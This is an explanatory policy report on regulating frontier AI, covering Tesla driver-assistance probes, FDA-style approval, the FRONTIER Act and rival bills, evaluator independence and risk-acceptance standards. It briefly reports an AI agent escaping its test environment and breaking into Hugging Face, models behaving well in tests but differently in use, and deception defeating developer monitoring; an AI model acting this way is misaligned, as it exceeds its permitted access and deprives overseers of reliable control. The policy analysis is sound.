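Tesla discontinued Autopilot in the United States in January 2026. The month before, a California judge had ruled that the name misled consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). State officials gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name and did not suspend the company's licence to make cars. Tesla still sells Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also requires the driver to pay attention.

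NHTSA is now investigating that system in 3.2 million cars, and in March 2026 it moved the inquiry to the stage it must complete before it can seek a recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the system may fail to detect when glare or dust blocks its cameras, or may warn the driver only just before a crash. NHTSA had linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis suggested that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine. A separate inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns reports that the software broke traffic laws.

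Some safety investigations end without a formal recall. Electrek reports that Tesla released six software updates during an NHTSA inquiry into a feature that lets owners summon a parked car, and that the agency closed the case in April 2026. This is quicker than a dispute over a recall, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

The public can check little of this. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal Tesla crashes in partly blacked-out federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). The records list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged, which does not establish that either system caused the deaths.

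### Would an FDA for AI work?

Waiting for crashes and then ordering repairs is a poor way to handle a danger that could kill thousands of people at once. Several politicians, researchers and AI executives have therefore proposed giving an agency a veto over frontier models. Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell asked what conditions make the FDA's approval method work and whether frontier AI meets them. They took no position on whether it is the best method even for drugs.

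| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A product the law can define | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Firms the regulator can identify | A company that sponsors each application | A few known leaders, but many possible deployers and smaller developers |
| Tests that measure the risk | Established measures, such as signs of liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
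| Development and testing that outsiders can see | Registered trials in hospitals | Large training runs may be visible, but much testing is private |
| Power to stop unapproved activity | Drug law, doctors and insurers | Copies and foreign developers may escape the rules |

An AI product is hard to define because a model changes as it passes from one company to another. A company may fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose, or give it tools that let it act on other computers. Either change could create a danger that the approved version didn't have. If every change needed approval, the agency would face an enormous queue, but if none did, a developer could get a cautious version approved and sell something else. These changes also make evidence harder to combine. A regulator can learn about a drug from a thousand patients who take it, but a thousand reports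 about a model may concern versions that behave differently.

A deeper problem is that tests predict harm less reliably for AI models than for drugs. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure. If the drug caused it in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%, so the regulator can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. This calculation works because doctors know what liver failure is and future patients will resemble those in the trial. Neither condition holds for a model that might help someone design a weapon. Nobody has a full list of the harms to look for, and a malicious user will search for the one request in a million that gets past the safeguards.

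Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two forms of this uncertainty. People may know what could go wrong but not how likely it is, or they may not know what could go wrong at all. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly look for harms they have already imagined. Regulators tested financial institutions in a similar way before the 2008 crisis and did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn to behave well in tests but differently in use, a problem that drug trials don't have.

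Risks from AI can also spread beyond the people who use it. A drug that fails its trials usually harms nobody outside them, but an AI model that fails its tests could still be stolen. An agent can also cause damage during testing, before anyone applies for approval, as happened with Hugging Face. One country's veto would also give limited protection if a developer elsewhere released an equally dangerous model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs.

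They leave open the possibility that approval could eventually work if developers and researchers established reliable signs of dangerous capability, if inspectors could see what developers train and test, and if an authority could detect and punish anyone who avoided the rules. The huge cost of training frontier models may help, because it could limit the number of developers and because suppliers of computing power can notice a very large training run. This advantage would shrink if small models became dangerous too.

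Registration, incident reports and common testing methods could provide the knowledge needed for stricter AI rules. The FDA's present powers likewise followed decades of weaker drug law. Countries might also learn from one another. Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and later tightened them, although a simple theory of competition between countries would predict that rules loosen over time.

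Drug law advanced gradually, partly through disasters, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to correct the rules afterwards. This is the best argument for giving an agency a veto before the science is ready, but the agency would still not know which models to refuse. Without a reliable test, it could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence, or block a safe one for years.

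### Which features suit general-purpose models?

The AI Now Institute also found that the FDA's method is best suited to a finished application with a known purpose, such as the triage tool, though it did not endorse a new AI agency. Evaluators of such an application also need to know about the underlying model, so AI Now wants developers of general-purpose models to document those models, including their training data.

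The duty to produce evidence before release is the part of approval that carries over most easily to the general-purpose model itself. A law could require a developer to register its safety tests in advance, run them and give an authority every result, including the bad ones. The authority could refuse a release if the developer skipped a test or hid a result, even before experts agreed on how much danger is too much. This veto would be weaker than the FDA's, and this year's bills for testing frontier models differ on whether to go further.

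The authority's power would have to begin before sale, as the FDA's does. A drug company needs the agency's permission to start human trials, since the trials themselves can injure people. A comparable rule for AI could require developers to get permission before testing agents with advanced hacking skills on computers that have any route to the internet. Plans for changes agreed in advance would also be useful for some updates, such as those to a filter against known attacks, but much less useful for a new model whose abilities nobody can predict.

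Car law lets regulators act before standards are finished. NHTSA could act on Autopilot because it only had to find an unreasonable risk, and a similar power would have let European authorities deal with dangerous AI products while the standards were late. To avoid a repeat of the Autopilot recall, developers should have to prove that their fixes work, and essential safeguards should be on by default. A chatbot's developer might show that the old attacks fail on the new version and that testers cannot easily find others. Checks before release matter most for published models, because no authority can recall them.

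Fees from drug companies help pay for the FDA's reviews. They give the agency enough staff, but AI Now warns that they also make it accountable to those companies for its budget. An AI regulator funded by fees, like the FINRA-style body described earlier, could face the same problem. It could also benefit from the kind of help the FDA gets from doctors and insurers, who can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they consider useless. If hospitals and other large buyers had the test results, they could similarly refuse to buy AI products they consider useless.

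## Who would test the most capable models, and who could stop a release?

No US law requires a developer to pass a safety test before it releases a frontier model. Several proposals would give outsiders the right to test such models and let the government stop a dangerous one. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July. Federally licensed private organisations would judge the largest developers' safeguards, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency. Unlike drug makers, who need FDA approval to sell a new drug, developers would not need anybody's approval before a release.

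### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of that. The bill then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Size of developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
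|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed evaluator |

Under the federal bill, a large developer's auditor would check only whether the company follows its own plan, though a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for that plan. A very large developer's evaluator would also have to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough, which California's SB 53 leaves to the company. The federal bill would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

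Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model, a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model's deceptive behaviour defeats its developer's monitoring. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The sponsors introduced the bill the same week Congress learned that an AI system had escaped its test environment. Representative Erin Houchin called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. But if OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, as California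 alleges, the 72-hour reporting period would have started too late for a report to stop it.

### One bad report, day by day

The licensed evaluator of a very large developer must report at least every six months. If the evaluator finds that the developer's filters often fail to stop the model from helping people make biological weapons, it sends its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary on the same day.

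By day 14 the developer must tell the evaluator what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommendation. The evaluator then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary its own report, including the evaluator's opinion. It must also publish the evaluator's original findings by then, but may redact trade secrets and security details.

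If the evaluator still considers the new filters inadequate on day 21, the model can stay on sale. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting an evaluator's advice, although it tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to developers that, for example, refuse the evaluator access, miss a deadline or mislead the government. For a developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, the maximum fine for one continuing violation would be 1% of revenue. The published findings might worry the developer more, since customers could read them and victims could use them in court.

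The six-month cycle is also not tied to releases. A developer could release a new model a week after a good report, and millions of people might use it before the next report. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplemental report within seven days if the evaluator decides that a model's new capabilities invalidate an earlier finding. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

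The process is faster if the evaluator decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The evaluator must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even if it was still in development or used only internally. An order could therefore apply to models still in testing, like some of those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

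The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both take as long as the bill allows, the decision comes on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

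A company that violates an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully does so faces up to ten years in prison. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. Until the final order is issued, courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. A political appointee could therefore take a company's main product off the market for six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it.

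The bill would also stop any other official, including the president, from using a different law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The main limit on the government is the word "imminent", but it is weaker than it looks because the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". A government lawyer could argue that a model poses a present risk as soon as it can give material help with a weapon, even if nobody is planning an attack. A court might prefer the everyday meaning.

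### How the rival proposals differ

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a system closer to drug approval in September 2025. Their bill would bar developers from selling an advanced AI system until it met the required safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the tests, which would include red-teaming and evaluations by outside organisations. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the FRONTIER Act, $1 million is the maximum penalty.

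Hawley and Blumenthal also wanted the programme to produce evidence for a permanent law. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, calls for a plan that would use the test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomes the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and notes that the department could consider even nationalisation. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

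In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of the developer's conclusions. Anthropic left legislators to choose among several ways of blocking a model. One option was an agency that could ban further releases if a developer skipped an evaluation or if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might have to go to court first, and might be forbidden to act on its own assessment of the risk.

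OpenAI's blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The gate would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government. That could strongly motivate developers with large government contracts, but would matter little to those without any.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring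 AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. These laboratories already handle secret nuclear weapons research, which private evaluators may be unable to see.

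The newest proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which its sponsors outlined on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

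| Proposal | Who would test or check | Who could stop a model | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy, with outside evaluators | No sale until the system meets the criteria | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Company proposal, June 2026 |
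| OpenAI's blueprint | Third-party auditors, among others | Government buyers, through the procurement gate | Company proposal, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private evaluators | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Senate draft | In dispute | The government, subject to court challenge | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside reviewers | The government, in an emergency | Outline published in November 2026 |

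None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began with five co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote that month, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

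The Senate talks had stopped by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cantwell has since published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. President Trump was another obstacle. Two weeks before he signed the voluntary White House Accord, he still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

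Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that three House members, two of them Democrats, are forming a caucus on AI safety. Democratic control may help proposals that leave more power to the states, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

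### Covering models or companies

The FRONTIER Act combines a rule about models with the kind of rule about companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. A company falls under the bill because of a model it trained, but its revenue and spending determine how much scrutiny it gets. The licensed evaluator examines the whole company, including its governance and internal use of models, not just one product.

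The bill counts a company as a very large developer only if it has both high spending and high revenue. This leaves out some companies that could be dangerous, because a model's danger does not depend on how much its developer earns. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI in three years but earned only $1 billion would need an auditor to check that it followed its plan, but not a licensed evaluator to judge whether the plan was any good.

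Anthropic's framework would cover this start-up if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development, since either high spending or high revenue would be enough. The framework sets the computing threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the bill's. Anthropic says developers may eventually need less computing power to train dangerous models, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then work better. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring them under the law.

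But a threshold based on capabilities would require someone to test a model before knowing whether the law covers it. Computing power and spending are poor measures of danger, but a developer can calculate both in advance. A legislature could keep them as the default threshold and let the agency extend the law to a smaller developer when there is specific evidence that its model is dangerous.

### Who pays the evaluator?

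Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer hires its own evaluator. Only a handful of companies would count as very large developers, so an evaluator that lost one contract could lose much of its income, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Anthropic calls the danger "evaluator shopping", because a developer could choose the least demanding evaluator.

The bill gives evaluators some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the evaluator had already found the fault and recommended an adequate fix. An evaluator worried about its licence might recommend every fix it could think of, including expensive ones that did little good. The Under Secretary would also write rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

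Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might be willing to do the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But under this rule, a careless evaluator would risk only losing its licence.

Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with public money or a common industry fund. A government agency could rate evaluators on the quality of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, so a developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. Random assignment seems better, but it requires several competent evaluators, and Anthropic says a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. Cantwell's national laboratories would not depend on developers' fees, but they would answer to a government that might want a particular result.

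Whoever pays it, a licensed evaluator would have more power than METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Under the bill, an evaluator could demand records, staff interviews and access to systems, and its report would have to describe any important limit on its access.

### The aircraft comparison

People who want compulsory tests often compare frontier models with airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it. But the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work, an arrangement that failed with the Boeing 737 MAX.

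The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at one time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA staff working on the aircraft did not learn of the change until after the first crash. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

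The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked their own employer's work, though they would still depend on the developer for information. The bill gives them access on request, but an evaluator can't request the records of a change it doesn't know about. Requiring developers to tell evaluators promptly about every significant change to a model or its safeguards would reduce this danger.

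The FAA also had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash but did not. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after many other countries had done so.

A Secretary of Commerce might hesitate for similar reasons. Suspending a popular model would disrupt thousands of businesses, and the evidence of danger would probably be less clear than after an aircraft crash. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would reduce this problem for new models, because a developer couldn't release one until it met the criteria. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market, so slow officials would also hold back safe models.

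### What if the tests do not exist?

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the most important parts of OpenAI's blueprint, including its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. It says the blueprint presents its obligations as a list, although they have to be met in order and early steps are missing.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accepts that no existing test can show a model is safe and argues that this is a reason to license private evaluators. Testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they cannot tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. The article argues that a licensed industry would attract money and talent to this work, which a few small organisations such as METR now do with whatever access they can negotiate.

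The FRONTIER Act follows the same reasoning. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own tests and explains how it will keep them up to date. But the Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses meet the bill's standard of acceptable risk. If the science is as immature as critics think, an honest official might be unable to make that finding for any applicant. Very large developers must hire a licensed evaluator within a year after the first suitable one gets its licence, so if none were licensed, the duty would never begin. A less scrupulous official could license evaluators whose tests were not good enough, and the public might trust their reports too much.

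The duty to hire an evaluator would be slow to take effect even if nothing ran late. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first evaluator were licensed that day, developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one. The emergency power has no such delay, so for the first year or more the Secretary might have to use it without an evaluator's report.

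Some of the other proposals depend less on finished tests. The Senate draft's duty of care would let the government ask whether a developer took reasonable precautions, much as a court does in a negligence case. Judges could compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. But a developer could not be sure in advance what the law required. Under Anthropic's version, an agency could act because a developer had skipped an evaluation or denied the evaluator enough access. This gives developers clearer notice, but it would not catch one that ran every available test and still missed the danger.

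### Should federal law displace state laws?

A frontier developer sells much the same model in every state. If California, New York and Illinois each require a different audit, the developer pays three times for similar information, so one national law could save money without making anybody less safe. But preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, would leave people with less protection than before if the federal law were weaker or a federal agency enforced it badly.

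Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

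The FRONTIER Act displaces fewer state laws, although its preemption has no end date. States could not set their own requirements for developers to make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of how they manage it, or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its public nuisance case against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal law. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases.

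The bill would start preempting state law as soon as it was enacted, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. For much of that time, a developer might have no duty under state or federal law to follow a safety plan. The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and it is unclear whether "new" exempts laws already in force.

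The incident-reporting clause is also broader than the rest of the bill, because it covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", not just a frontier model. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring the developer of the emergency triage tool to report failures, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require that developer to report them. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "frontier" before "AI model".

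The other proposals differ widely on whether federal law should override state law. The Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic argues that Congress should displace state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, it says, following the federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

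### Rules that the companies help to write

The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI propose would bind both companies, and may also benefit them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would campaign for strong rules. Newsweek reports that Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, responded by complaining that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

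Parts of Anthropic's framework do favour developers. It gives them 15 days to report a critical incident, five times as long as the FRONTIER Act allows. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in on that ground. Other parts would burden Anthropic itself, including fines that rise with worldwide revenue and evaluators' freedom to publish their criticisms.

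Binding rules could also help a careful developer by imposing the same costs on its rivals, but the public would gain from that too. The charge that large companies want to drive out small ones is weaker here than for many other rules, because both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act exempt small developers from the most expensive duties. A better reason for suspicion is that the companies know far more about their models than Congress does, so they can tell which definitions, deadlines and exceptions will matter most.

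## How safe is safe enough?

The developer of a triage tool could always test it on another thousand patients or add one more safeguard. A law that requires safeguards therefore needs a standard for when the developer may stop. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) cites a definition of acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Regulators in older fields use at least four standards that are more practical, and the same product can pass one and fail another.

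### Four standards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aircraft design rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of its parts. For example, if each of three independent flight computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and any one of them can fly the aircraft, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion.

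British workplace law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, this has meant that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A machine guard that costs £20,000 and prevents £10,000 of expected injuries would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer would probably still have to fit it. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". British nuclear regulators combine it with fixed limits. They consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, they expect the operator to keep reducing the risk where practicable.

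Drug regulators ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They might approve a cancer drug that kills one patient in a hundred if it saves many more, but would reject a headache pill with the same risk. The patients who take the risk are usually the ones who stand to benefit, and they can refuse the drug.

The remaining standard is best current practice, which European laws often call the "state of the art". An inspector can compare a product with its best competitors without estimating probabilities. But this standard is weak if the whole industry is careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tugs had none either.

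### One model under each standard

Suppose a new model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. Under a rule that requires only that the benefits exceed the expected cost, the model could be released as long as the probability of catastrophe was below 10%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times stricter than that threshold.

Now suppose *p* is 5%, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would lower it to 4%. The safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

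| Standard | Must the developer add the safeguard? | May it release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Adding it would not be enough | No, because 4% is still 400 times the limit |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Yes, because it prevents ten times what it costs | Yes, with the safeguard, unless the law also sets a limit |
| Benefits outweigh risks | No, because the expected harm is already only $50 billion | Yes |
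| Best current practice | Only if leading developers already use it | Yes, once it matches them |

A fixed limit can be very wasteful. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 5,000, the expected harm would be $200 million, and the limit would mean giving up $100 billion of benefits to avoid it. A fixed limit can also be more lenient than the benefit test. A trivial app worth $10 million, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe, would pass the limit but fail the benefit test, because its expected harm is $50 million.

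The benefit test's main weakness is that it adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A frontier model's customers and shareholders may receive most of the benefits, while outsiders bear much of the risk. The test also allows risks to accumulate. If ten developers each released a model with a 5% risk of catastrophe, all ten releases would pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, assuming the risks were independent.

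### Which standard do the AI texts use?

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "judged acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. It sets no numerical limit and does not say who judges, so the developer usually does. The 2021 draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable because almost any product could be made a little safer at enormous cost. They preferred a test of reasonableness based on negligence law and the EU's medical device rules.

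The final Act says "as far as technically feasible" instead. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads Article 9 as combining ALARP with the state of the art, so a developer may stop when further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. This reading is plausible because Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" reduce. But a safeguard can be technically feasible and still ruinously expensive, so a court could read the duty more strictly. Neither reading settles how much bias is acceptable. Teichmann notes that the Act leaves standards bodies and regulators to work this out over time.

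The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the drug standard. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Because the bill counts a single incident with just over $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion could pass this test even if it were certain to cause such an incident. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate benefits, and evaluators would have to judge forecasts of medical discoveries as well as disasters.

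In its June framework, Anthropic suggested that an agency could act if an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards in use. This resembles a fixed limit but doesn't specify a number, so one evaluator might call a 1 in 1,000 chance significant, while another might set the threshold at 5%.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, is more specific about harm. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, with the same minimum casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. The draft still doesn't say how likely the catastrophe must be. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that a federal court would decide whether to block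 a model and would have to consider how doing so would harm the developer, its users and the public, which is part of the benefit test. The Commerce Department could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model, so each judge might draw the line differently.

### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

AI models have no equivalent of the three flight computers. If a developer uses one copy of a model to check another, both may have the same blind spot, so multiplying their failure rates would make the system look far safer than it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD.AI article on discussions at the AI Action Summit, warns readers to "beware the analogy" with aviation and nuclear power.

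Experts' guesses vary too much to settle the question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These estimates cover all future AI, but if they applied to the model in the example, it would pass the benefit test on the median and fail on the mean.

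Some researchers instead build estimates from smaller quantities that are easier to measure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected annual harm from each kind of cyberattack as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the damage from a success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a new model raised the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, it would raise the expected harm to $360 million, an increase of $160 million. The calculation then adjusts for how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download may do more harm than one offered only to trusted customers.

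The real inputs are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that cost by 1%, the extra harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They describe their other inputs, such as success rates, as illustrative. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

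*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) adds that rare, enormous attacks may account for much of the expected harm, and a few years of records may contain none of them. Suitable experts were so scarce that the researchers consulted human experts about AI's effect in only one of their risk models and used language models to simulate an expert panel for the others. Simulated panels may be useful for research, but they would be a weak basis for taking a product off the market. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one event affects the probability of others. A network makes each assumption visible and open to challenge, but it can't supply the missing data.

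### Capability thresholds

A regulator can avoid some of these calculations by setting a capability threshold rather than a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can perform a dangerous task. For example, a law might require stronger filters and better protection against theft for any model that helps untrained people complete a particular laboratory procedure. Testers can't observe the chance of an epidemic, but they can observe whether people complete the procedure with the model's help.

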